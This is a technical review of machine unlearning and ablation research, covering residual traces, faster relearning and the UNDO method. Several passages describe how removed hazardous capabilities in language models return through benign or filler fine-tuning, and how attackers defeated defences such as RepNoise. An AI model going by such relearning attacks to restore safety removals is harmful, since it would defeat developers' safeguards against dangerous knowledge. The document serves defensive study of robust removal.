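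Backups also make it harder to choose what to remove. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on measurements of the intact model, including the component's activity and the effect of ablating it alone. Their method therefore measures each component's effect before and after removing the main heads and looks for an increase. It scored 0.941 at distinguishing the known backups from other heads, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A developer could use it to find backups of a removed capability and ablate them too.

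### Whether recovery needs the emptied units

Miao and Dobs' experiment shows most clearly that a network can recover a function without using the ablated units. Their face filters stayed off throughout retraining, and face recognition still returned in full. Masking the units for Korean may not stop a bilingual model from relearning Korean if the rest of the model has room for it. The experiment also shows that a network may reuse emptied units if they remain trainable, although surviving connections could explain why those units returned to the same function.

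Miao and Dobs's comparison doesn't show whether freed capacity makes relearning faster, because they compared accuracy at the end of retraining, when the networks with and without permanent ablation had both recovered. One could have needed far fewer steps than the other. A network with less spare capacity might also have failed to recover fully under permanent ablation.

The retraining experiments also do not separate the effect of a residual trace from the effect of the new data. In every case of recovery, the retraining rewarded the target function, either through examples of the task or through the outputs of an intact model. None of the experiments compared the speed of relearning with that of a network that had never had the function. Given the same data and the same number of usable units, such a network might have learned to recognize the faces or mark the place names just as quickly.

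## Traces of a lost skill and faster relearning

If a network relearns a lost skill faster than a comparable network learns it for the first time, its earlier training has probably left a trace. The retraining experiments on ablated networks did not include this comparison. Other researchers have made it, but with networks that lost a skill through further training rather than ablation.

### Savings in people and in early networks

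In *Memory* (1885), the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to detect memories he could no longer recall. He memorized lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each list twice without error, then relearned them after a delay. After 19 minutes, relearning took 58 percent less work than the first learning. It took about a third less after a day and still about a fifth less after 31 days. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results from one person who spent 70 hours on the task.

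If memory strength grows at a constant rate during study, savings equal the fraction of the memory that survives. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, assume such a rate, ν, so L seconds of study produce a strength of νL. If a fraction f of this survives, relearning for Lₜ seconds has to restore the rest, so νL = fνL + νLₜ. Rearranging gives the savings, (L − Lₜ)/L = f.

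Neural networks usually improve quickly at first and then slowly, so savings of 20 percent do not mean that 20 percent of the skill survived. The savings also depend on the score at which the researcher stops counting steps. Suppose a filtered model reaches 70 percent accuracy on a task after 1,000 steps and 90 percent after 4,000, and a model that once had the skill reaches each score 200 steps sooner. The savings are 20 percent at the lower score and 5 percent at the higher one.

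Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, measured savings in a small network that learned addition. They trained it first on sums involving 1, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums involving 2. It then got only 12.5 percent of the first set right. After five more passes through data that mixed the old sums with new ones involving 3, it got 97.5 percent of the old sums right.

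Over those five passes, the network did about as well on the new sums as on the old ones, so much of its early speed came from what it knew about addition in general. The savings appeared over 25 passes, in which the network made fewer errors on the old sums than on the new ones. A fresh network learned both sets equally easily, so the new sums were a fair control.

Earlier training can speed up later learning even when the task is new. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught an image network ten related tasks in turn, such as telling whether a picture contained a red object, while it kept practising the earlier ones. The network needed less training each time it returned to an old task. From the third task on, new tasks also became easier to learn. The sequence was short and the tasks were closely related, which may be why the network did not lose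 plasticity. A researcher who does not control for this general improvement could mistake it for a trace of a particular skill.

### Why relearning some items can restore others

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that a network can recover lost associations without retraining on them. They taught a network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, then disrupted this knowledge by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much, although the pairs had nothing in common. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten. (Their network had an extra set of quickly decaying weights, but the explanation does not depend on these.)

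The network stores each pair across many weights, and the same weights help store other pairs. Learning something new shifts these weights. Retraining on some of the old pairs pushes them back towards their old values, which also improves performance on the old pairs that weren't retrained.

Suppose a network with two weights and one linear output is trained to give 3 for inputs of (1, 1) and 2 for inputs of (1, 0). On a graph with one weight on each axis, the pairs of weights that satisfy the first association form a line, and those that satisfy the second form another. The two lines cross at the weights (2, 1). Later learning moves the weights away from this point. Retraining on the first association moves them straight towards the first line, and from most starting points this also brings them closer to the second.

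For example, if later learning changes the weights to (2.6, 1.2), the outputs become 3.8 and 2.6. A gradient step of size 0.25 on the first association then lowers both weights by 0.2, which changes the outputs to 3.4 and 2.4. This reduces the error on the second association from 0.6 to 0.4 without any training on it. If later learning had changed the weights to (2.2, 0.4) instead, a step of the same size on the first association would have raised the second error from 0.2 to 0.3. If later learning moves the weights in a random direction, training on the first association helps the second in three cases out of four, because the angle between the two input vectors is 45 degrees and 1 − 45/180 = 0.75.

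Hinton and Plaut calculated how much retraining on some associations improves the others in a network with no hidden layer and random inputs of zeros and ones. At the start of retraining, a step on one association improves another, on average, a quarter as much as a step on the second association itself. If a step on an association improves it by one unit, retraining on 50 of 100 associations improves each of the others by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units and each retrained one by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units. The others therefore improve 94 percent as much as the retrained ones. With ten retrained associations, the figure is 77 percent. The effect weakens as retraining continues, and a step on one association improves another much less in large networks whose inputs average zero.

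A network that had never learned the associations should not improve in this way, because its errors on different random pairs would be unrelated. The improvement is therefore evidence of a residual trace. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) measures it as the drop in error on the associations left out of retraining. If the same effect occurs in language models, a small sample of the forget set could restore much more than the sample itself contains. (Recovery from data with none of the removed material would be a stronger result, since the retrained pairs here belonged to the lost set.)

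### Speech models that switched languages

International adoptees can keep traces of a birth language they no longer speak. Korean-born adoptees raised in Sweden and the Netherlands have relearned Korean speech sounds unusually quickly. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated whether ordinary learning could produce this effect without any biological change. They trained speech-recognition models on one language, switched them abruptly to another, and later retrained them on the first.

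Each model had about 109 million parameters. A 12-layer encoder processed the sound, and a decoder turned the result into text. In the main example, the models trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French, with all their weights still trainable. The researchers left out the usual reduction in step size late in training. With that reduction, traces of German might have survived only because later updates were too small to erase them.

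The models soon seemed to lose their ability to transcribe German. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9 percent, compared with 25.4 percent when the audio was shuffled. However, Plantinga and colleagues measured this by connecting the changing encoder to the original German decoder, so the test shows only that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's signals. The encoder may still have retained some information about German. In French, the models eventually reached 93.6 percent, almost the same as models trained only on French (93.7 percent).

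The researchers then trained the models on German again and counted the steps they needed to reach 70 percent accuracy. The German–French models needed 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only models (95 percent confidence interval 12.3 to 16.2 percent) and 12.8 percent fewer than models that had switched from English to French (10.9 to 14.8 percent).

The English–French models are an important comparison because the French-only models differ from the German–French ones in more than their lack of German. Learning any two languages in turn might make a model better at learning the next one. Knowledge of another Germanic language might also help, since German shares many sounds with related languages. The English–French models had both advantages but had never been exposed to German.

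If a French-only model needed 1,000 steps, a German–French model would need 857 and an English–French model about 983. Earlier training on English would therefore save less than 2 percent of the steps, so nearly all of the German–French model's 14.3 percent saving seems to come from German itself. This experiment separated the effect of German from that of earlier training in general by changing what the models had learned before, while a control skill does something similar by changing what they learn afterwards.

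The trace was mainly in the encoder's first four layers. Simple classifiers recognized German speech sounds more accurately when trained on these layers' activations from German–French models than on those from English–French or French-only models. The advantage was gone in the last four layers.

Plantinga and colleagues also compared the models by which German recordings each one represented as similar. In the first four layers, the German–French models remained more like German-only models than the French-only models did, and this resemblance stopped fading after about 15,000 updates on French. But the English–French models showed nearly as much resemblance (6.3 percent above the baseline, compared with 8.3 percent for the German–French models), and the confidence intervals overlapped. On this measure, a trace of German is hard to distinguish from general knowledge of Germanic sounds, so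 the relearning test is better evidence.

Averaged over four pairs of languages, the resemblance peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and was slightly weaker after 8,400, so more training did not always leave a larger trace. In models that switched from English to French, however, the resemblance kept growing. The researchers did not report whether the speedup in relearning followed the same pattern.

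To test whether the early layers caused the faster relearning, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between German–French and French-only models. They briefly trained parts of the swapped layers on French to fit them to their new models, and then taught the models German. Because both models received layers from the other, any general damage from the swap should have affected both. The gap in relearning speed was smallest when the models had swapped their first four layers. The researchers state in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but their detailed results support only the claim that it shrank most with this swap.

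### Matching outputs without matching weights

A network's outputs can change completely while the computation behind an old skill stays largely intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They took a small language model that could count the letter "a" and fine-tuned it to count "b". In the training strings, "b" always occurred once more than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

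After fine-tuning, the model did badly at counting "a", but deleting 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the skill if the fine-tuning had used a small step size. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing skill a "wrapper". When they retrained the model to count "a", it recovered in about 3,000 steps. A model that had originally learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size to learn to count "a". In models that had practised counting "b" more often before fine-tuning, the old skill came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

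They found a similar but less certain effect in models that wrote short stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model included a twist in 12 percent of its stories, the same proportion as a model that had never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included one in 56 percent of its stories and the other model in 31 percent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 percent. By 3,000 steps, the model that had never trained on twists was slightly ahead, with 81 percent against 75. All these percentages are rounded sixteenths, so each may be based on only 16 stories.

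Lee and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which a model's outputs nearly matched those of a filtered model. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both English and Korean text, and trained another model from random weights to do the same. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the English-only model's probability for each possible next token and q is the copying model's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it approached zero for both copying models.

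They then trained both copies and the English-only model on about 8 million tokens of Korean over 500 steps. They tried ten step sizes and used the best result at each point, to represent an attacker who could choose the most effective size. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two at every step size. The copy that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only model.

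The results were similar for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues took a model with 300 million parameters that had learned all four operations and trained it to imitate a model trained only on addition and subtraction. When they then trained it on multiplication and division, it relearned them much faster than an imitator that had started from random weights. For both experiments, they give learning curves but no overall figure for how much faster the relearning was.

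The copy that started from random weights shows that copying did not itself make Korean easier to learn. Both copies had the same design, nearly the same outputs and the same relearning data. They differed in the weights they had started from, so the faster relearning must have come from those weights. A developer could therefore succeed in making a model behave as if it had never learned Korean and still leave a trace that makes Korean easy to relearn. (The removal method that Lee and colleagues propose adds noise to the weights before copying, in order to damage such traces.)

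But this experiment separates a trace of Korean from a general advantage less clearly than Plantinga and colleagues' does, because the bilingual model's earlier training could have made it quicker to learn any new language. A useful control would be a model trained on English and Japanese, then trained to copy the same English-only model. If it learned Korean as quickly as the formerly bilingual model, the advantage would not be specific to Korean. A trace of Korean still seems more likely, because half of the bilingual model's original training was in Korean.

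### Faster relearning without emptied units

Freed capacity cannot explain the faster relearning in either of the main experiments, because the researchers removed the skill without zeroing or resetting any units, and the models they compared had the same number of units. The relearning data cannot explain it either, because the models without the earlier skill received the same kind of data and learned more slowly. The remaining explanation is that earlier training left something in the weights.

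Freed capacity alone seems unlikely to explain why the models relearned German faster. Units that had responded only to German might have fallen out of use during the French training and become available again later. But then units that had responded only to English should also have become available in the English–French models, and those models learned German barely faster than the French-only ones. Disused units could still have helped if they had kept connections suited to German, but those connections would be a residual trace.

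These results show that a trace is enough to speed up relearning, but they do not rule out an additional effect of freed capacity in an ablated network. Ablation might also leave a trace of a different size than further training on English does. Deleting the units that matter most for Korean could destroy structure that further training would leave in place. However, ablation tends to spare units that also serve English, and the trace in the speech models was in early layers that process basic features of sound, which every spoken language needs. If the traces in text models are in similarly shared layers, a developer could not delete those layers without also damaging the model's English.

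## Return without training on the removed material

A removed capability can return even when the later training data include no examples of it. Screening the data can't prevent this, because there are no such examples to remove. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough that researchers can also train a model without the removed material for an exact comparison.

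### Forgotten images that other images restore

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained an 18-layer network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and then tried to remove what it had learned from 500 of them. All 500 were atypical airplanes, which a network often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. A model trained without the 500 images gets just under half of them right, so a return of the removed knowledge could show up as higher accuracy. If the removed images had been typical airplanes, a return would be impossible to detect, because a model can recognize nearly all of those after training only on the other 4,500 airplanes.

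The researchers tried several removal methods. Random relabelling gives each forgotten image a new random label at every training step. SCRUB pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones and keeps its predictions on the retain set close to them. Circuit Breakers does something similar with internal activations. After each method, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was near 50 percent, like the filtered model's. Ten passes through the retain set then raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent in the unlearned models but barely changed it in the filtered model.

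Training on the retained images alone therefore doesn't teach a network to recognize the missing ones. Freed capacity can't explain the return either, since these methods empty no units. The networks must have kept a residual trace, which training on other images made effective again. Images from the original training set seem to restore recognition best. When the researchers fine-tuned a network treated with SCRUB on test images that weren't in its training set, recognition of the forgotten airplanes recovered less. Hinton and Plaut's explanation for recovered associations may apply here too, with training on the retained images moving the weights back towards values that also fitted the forgotten ones.

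A common privacy test, which uses a network's loss to predict whether an image was in the training data, did not detect the trace. Its accuracy was 51.6 percent for SCRUB and 52.2 percent for the filtered model, where chance is 50 percent.

Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the effect was smaller on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. SCRUB evidently removed little there, since it lowered accuracy on the forgotten photographs only to 85.7 percent. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised that accuracy to 93.4 percent, while the filtered model's fell from 67.5 to 63.5 percent.

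Two of the methods resemble ablation. Weight Dropout sets a random 20 percent of the weights to zero, and Weight Attenuation halves every weight. Both then fine-tune the network on the retain set. The researchers graph the later recovery of these networks but don't give exact numbers. Both methods moved the weights about as far as two others that partly resisted relearning, so a partial recovery seems likely. Even exact numbers would reveal little about targeted ablation, because neither method chooses weights for their importance to the forgotten images.

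The table covers a removal method that fine-tunes the network on the retain set with strong weight decay and never uses the forget set. It shows accuracy after removal and after ten more passes through the same retain set without weight decay.

| Passes during removal | Forgotten images, after removal | Forgotten images, after fine-tuning | Test images, after removal | Test images, after fine-tuning |
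|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 88.2 | 92.8 |

The network trained on the same images during removal and during the fine-tuning that brought back the forgotten airplanes. The main difference between the two phases was the weight decay. The network's accuracy on test images also fell during removal and rose during fine-tuning, which suggests that the forgotten airplanes may have come back because fine-tuning repaired more general damage.

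### Repairing retained skills

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, propose this explanation for language models. Suppose a developer trains a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model could lose the fact itself, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital", or stop treating "is" as a sign that an answer follows. The last two changes also impair the model's recall of many other facts. Later training on those facts repairs the damage, and "Paris" returns too if the model never lost the fact itself.

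To measure the overlap, they compared the weight changes that unlearning different facts would cause in a model with 1 billion parameters. The changes for the Paris fact and for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. More distant facts scored about 0.08. These scores don't measure how much knowledge the model lost.

They then tested the explanation with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge when its loss on retained data had risen by 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning never restored accuracy above the recorded level. On this account, later training reverses only the part of unlearning that also damaged retained skills. For example, if a model's accuracy fell from 60 to 50 percent before its retained skills suffered, and then to 30 percent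 as they did, fine-tuning could bring it back to 50 percent but not to 60.

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held in their runs, so it is not a general constant. In their main experiments, they had the model unlearn a set of hazardous facts, retrained it on 80 percent of them, and tested it on the other 20 percent. The fine-tuning data therefore excluded the tested facts but included closely related removed material.

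CIR, a method the researchers designed to avoid the shared damage, provides stronger support. Before computing each weight change, it removes the directions in the model's activations and gradients that are common to many texts. It stops when the loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1 percent. Under that limit, no rival method lowered accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point, so the researchers allowed the rivals a 3 percent rise. After fine-tuning, CIR's effect was 80 times that of the best rival on biology questions and 30 times on computer security questions. These ratios are large partly because the rivals had almost no lasting effect. Letting CIR do ten times more damage added little that survived fine-tuning, as the explanation predicts.

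This result may be compatible with Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that networks resist relearning better when removal has moved their weights further, although the two seem to conflict. A very selective removal leaves later training almost nothing to repair. After a large change, later training may repair the retained skills in a new way that doesn't restore the removed one.

### Harmless text in a familiar form

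If repair is the cause, the most effective fine-tuning data should be data that uses the damaged structure, whatever its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests this with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The target questions asked for the full names of those ten. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

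The questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors did, under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, the questions about different authors restored names within a few updates, while those about the same authors restored none, even though they contained the names. The paper attributes the difference to sentence form. The questions about different authors had a similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters would have to change to turn one question into the other.

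Damage repair would explain the result well. Unlearning may have suppressed the model's general way of answering questions about full names, and practice with other names may then have rebuilt it. But the two sets also differed in that the model had unlearned the questions about the ten authors and retained the ones about other authors, which could account for some of the advantage.

Fine-tuning on meaningless text can restore forgotten knowledge. An earlier benchmark had found that text on the same topic as the forgotten material restored the most, but that benchmark gave larger datasets more training steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training. In its test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. A developer who screens fine-tuning data only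 by topic could therefore miss text that restores a capability.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Knowledge can also disappear and return within a single round of training. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies spurious forgetting, in which a model seems to lose knowledge that it still stores. The researchers trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. For each question, such as a person's home town, group A's answers came from one half of a list and group B's from the other. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

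The model's recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

A minimal model reproduces this pattern. It represents each fact by a key

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

where μ is a direction common to all facts, e is a random direction specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix to turn it into a score for each answer.

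All the keys contain μ, so a training step on the new facts also shifts the hidden states of the old facts, by about −α times the average gradient for the new facts. These gradients point in similar directions because the new answers are all in B's half, so every hidden state shifts in the same direction. The shift makes B's answers more likely and hides A's, but it preserves most of the differences between A's facts.

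The rescaling step explains the recovery. Suppose a hidden state has a part of size 1 that is specific to its fact, and a common shift of size s at right angles to it. Rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 1/√(1 + s²), which is 0.32 when s is 3 and 0.89 when s is 0.5. Early in training, the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so making them smaller reduces the loss, and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new facts, their specific parts point to the right answers. A large shift now increases the loss, so gradient descent shrinks the shift, and A's facts become readable again. Without rescaling, the collapse in the minimal model is permanent. The slow decline at the end comes from accumulating changes to individual facts.

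In the small language model, subtracting the average change in A's answer scores removed the collapse entirely, so the common shift caused it. The researchers also tested OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, on real facts it already knew. Its recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when the new training data paired invented people with random employers and cities. Recall did not recover when the data named the manufacturers of real products, even after the model had learned all of them. The researchers suggest that the shift remained useful in that case because a product's type hints at its manufacturer. Removing the largest direction from each weight matrix's change restored recall of most of the old facts, so the model still stored them.

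Palit and colleagues used only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways too. They also studied ordinary forgetting, not deliberate removal. Their mechanism nevertheless resembles the one Sondej and Yang propose. In both, training makes one change shared by many items and smaller changes to individual items, and further training can reverse the shared change if that lowers the loss on the new data. If a removal has suppressed Korean mainly through a shared change, whether later fine-tuning brings it back could depend on the dataset.

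### Removing one thing after another

A developer may have to remove several things in turn, and each removal is further training that could restore what an earlier one removed. Shi and colleagues tested this by removing dozens of sets of images from classifiers, one set at a time, with five unlearning methods. When each set was a random 1 percent of the training data, later removals worked less well. Accuracy on the last set after its removal was about 33.2 percent higher, on average, than when they removed only one set.

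When each set was a whole class of images, two of the methods kept removing new classes fairly well, but earlier classes returned. With one of them, SalUn, most of the classes removed between the 35th and 60th requests came back during later removals. The paper defines such a return as one that happens without renewed training on the earlier classes, although its formal definition of the retain set excludes only the class currently being removed. The paper uses "plasticity" to mean the ability to forget, and its experiments don't measure whether the networks also became slower to learn.

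Shi and colleagues explain both failures with a linear model and a squared-error loss. Suppose the model has one weight, θ, and the first forgotten example has input 1 and label y. Gradient ascent changes θ to θ + ρ(θ − y), where ρ is the step size, so the error θ − y grows by a factor of 1 + ρ. If later removals push in the same direction, the growth compounds. With ρ = 0.05, 60 removals multiply the error by about 19.

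With many weights and a retain set, each removal multiplies the weight vector by

A = I + M_F − λM_R

and subtracts a constant vector. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. M_F and M_R measure how strongly the forget and retain data respond to a change in each direction, and λ is the importance given to the retain data. Suppose M_F exceeds λM_R by at least ρ along some set of directions that every removal shares. Repeated multiplication then enlarges any component along those directions by at least (1 + ρ)ᵗ after t removals.

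If the weights kept growing like this, the network would soon be useless. If it continues to work, something must be counteracting the growth. Training may stop moving the weights along the shared directions, so new removals fail, or it may move them back, partly undoing earlier removals.

The theorem proves that the growth occurs, but not that it must lead to either failure. It also requires every update to keep the shared directions within the same set. The researchers extend it to neural networks by assuming that the weights stay close enough to their starting values for the outputs to change linearly with the weights, but exponential growth would eventually violate that assumption.

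The measurements are consistent with the explanation. Weight changes shrank over successive removals, and as removals began to fail, a declining share of each change lay along the main shared direction. However, the researchers calculated that direction from the weight changes themselves. Large early changes would dominate it, so some of the decline may be an artefact of the method.

Repeated removal can also do too much damage. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a language model with 6 billion parameters through 100 removals by gradient ascent. With a small step size, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent, and brief retraining restored it to 80.0 percent. With a step size six times as large, forget-set accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1 percent. Accuracy on the retain set also recovered only to 1.8 percent, so the larger step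 size had ruined the whole model.

### When to expect a return

If a bilingual model regains Korean while training only on English, the removal probably left intact much of what is specific to Korean, such as the embeddings of Korean tokens and the weights that select between Korean words, but disrupted something that English also uses. Training on English then tends to repair the shared part, because doing so lowers the loss on English text, and the surviving Korean parts may work again as a result.

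An ablation that deletes units serving both languages could create these conditions. If the ablation deletes only units that are inactive on English, training on English does not favor rebuilding their function. Miao and Dobs' experiment is consistent with this, since accuracy on faces declined further when they retrained the ablated network on objects alone. That result does not rule out a surviving trace, because training without faces can also cause ordinary forgetting.

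The capability is more likely to return when the new data come from the original training set or have the same form as the removed material. It is less likely to return when the removal barely affected the retained skills, or when it moved the weights so far that training repairs those skills in a different way. It may also not return when whatever is suppressing it helps the model fit the new data, although the capability is then only hidden.

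Emptied units alone would not cause a model to relearn Korean from English text. If an ablated model regains more Korean during English training than a model whose original training data excluded Korean, this suggests that the ablation left a trace of the capability.

Many removal procedures end by training on the retain set to repair other skills, and this kind of training restored accuracy on the forgotten airplanes. A developer should therefore test for the capability after the repair. They should test again after further training without the penalties used during removal, because accuracy on the airplanes rose again once Siddiqui and colleagues dropped the weight decay.

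## Adding noise to all the weights after removal

Copying an English-only model's outputs left a trace of Korean in the bilingual model, so Lee and colleagues proposed a method called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It suppresses a capability, damages all the weights and then rebuilds the skills the model should keep. The damaging step makes relearning slower, although it is a version of shrink-and-perturb, which other researchers use to help networks learn.

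### Suppress, damage and rebuild

UNDO has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with an ordinary unlearning method until it performs badly on the target capability.
2. Copy the suppressed model and replace each weight θ of the copy with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is a random initial weight.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs.

In the main experiments, the first step pushed the model's predictions on Korean text towards equal probability for every token. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the suppression looked almost complete.

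The second step replaces each weight θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is a random draw, α is the fraction of the old weight to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a draw of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Ash and Adams wrote shrink-and-perturb in the same form, as λθ + p, where λ is 1 − α and p is αβN. UNDO applies the formula to every trainable weight, including the token embeddings, where a trace of Korean could otherwise remain.

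Shrinking the weights does more harm to a language model than to a simple ReLU network, where it may only lower confidence. Scaling both the query and key matrices of an attention head to 40 percent of their original values reduces its attention scores to 16 percent for the same input, so the head spreads its attention more evenly over earlier tokens.

The third step uses unlabelled English and Korean text. The copy learns only from the suppressed model's predictions, which are nearly uniform on Korean, so it can't easily relearn Korean from the Korean text. Training stops when the copy reaches 95 percent of the suppressed model's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Only the first step needs labelled examples, which amount to about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

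Setting both α and β to 1 discards the old weights completely. Lee and colleagues tested this extreme case first, with three unlearning methods. The copies relearned much more slowly than the models that had only been suppressed, and in some cases about as slowly as the filtered model. The weakest result came from copying an arithmetic model whose suppression had gone badly, since a copy can only be as good as the model it imitates. That model had kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the best method.

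### How much damage it takes

Lee and colleagues then varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1, and retrained each model on the removed capability. They scored resistance to relearning as (U − S)/(F − S), where U, S and F are the results after relearning for the UNDO model, the model with suppression alone, and the filtered model. A score of 1 means the UNDO model resists relearning as well as the filtered one. If U, S and F were losses on Korean of 5.5, 4 and 6, the score would be 0.75.

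Larger values of α made relearning slower but also made the rebuilding take longer. For Korean, an α of 0.2 had a noticeable effect. For multiplication and division, meaningful improvement began at about 0.55. The strongest setting matched the filtered model and took 60 to 80 percent as much compute as training a filtered model from scratch. That compute is in addition to what was used to train the original model, so a developer who has not yet trained one would use less by filtering the data first, if they could identify what to filter.

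The size of the noise mattered much less. Lee and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 1 and found that noise helped when α was only 0.1. At higher α, the exact value of β made little difference, and smaller values often did as well as 1 or better. Most of the effect seems to come from shrinking the weights.

The damage seems to matter as well as the distillation. UNDO resisted relearning better than UNDIAL, which uses distillation without first damaging all the weights. It also did better than two methods designed to withstand fine-tuning, although all these methods differ in several ways.

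The results were less favourable on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons or computer attacks, then used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrank the weights without adding noise. Relearning slowed, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between lost general knowledge and resistance to relearning.

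Stronger damage was not practical with the available compute. In a separate comparison, the original model scored 55 percent on MMLU. After shrinking and rebuilding, it scored 49 percent with α = 0.25, 37 percent with α = 0.35, and 25 percent with α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing among four options. Lee and colleagues think the rebuilding was too short, at 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. In their small models, repair after α = 0.6 took about 20 percent of the pretraining data for arithmetic and 35 percent for language, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens.

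### Why the same operation can help or hinder

Shrink-and-perturb helps learning in some experiments and slows relearning in others, and a difference in strength doesn't explain why. Ash and Adams's setting of λ = 0.6 corresponds to α = 0.4. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robot navigation, moved a network's weights 30 percent of the way towards a random network every 50,000 training steps to counter loss of plasticity (α = 0.3, β = 1). In the bilingual model, an α of 0.2 was enough to slow the relearning of Korean.

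In each case, the operation discards part of what the old weights contain. This helps when they impair learning, as in Ash and Adams's warm-started networks, which generalized worse than freshly initialized ones, but hinders when they give the network a head start, as a trace of Korean does.

Noise can both restore plasticity and destroy the trace of a removed skill in the same model. Suppose a suppressed model needs 1,000 steps to learn Thai, a control skill as hard as Korean, but only 200 to relearn Korean because a trace of it remains. Adding noise restores some plasticity, so Thai now takes 800 steps. It also destroys most of the trace, so Korean now takes 720 steps, only 10 percent fewer than Thai. The model learns better in general but needs 3.6 times as many steps as before to relearn Korean.

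On this explanation, noise destroys the trace faster than it adds general plasticity. Alternatively, noise may damage the model's ability to learn anything, in which case Thai should also take longer to learn than before.

Lee and colleagues' results favour the first explanation. Some copies started from random weights, which held no trace, and the best of these copies learned Korean about as fast as the filtered model, so distillation had not made them poor learners. The most heavily damaged UNDO models also came close to the filtered model's speed. If the noise had impaired their general learning, they should have been slower, unless a surviving trace made up the difference. The suppression itself is also unlikely to explain the delay, because models with suppression alone recovered quickly.

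These models had probably lost little plasticity, because their training was far too short to cause the decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured. In a model trained for much longer, noise might restore more plasticity and delay relearning less.

Rebuilding English took longer as α increased. This could mean that noise damaged learning in general, but noise also erases much of what the model knows about English, so rebuilding should take longer even if the model learns as well as before.

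A little noise can even help someone undo a removal. Some of Lee and colleagues' attacks on Gemma began with shrink-and-perturb at α = 0.05. This made relearning much easier after RepNoise, which had held up better against other attacks. RepNoise removes a capability by disrupting the model's internal representations of the forbidden material. The noise may have restored some plasticity, and it may also have broken a fragile defence while leaving the trace intact.

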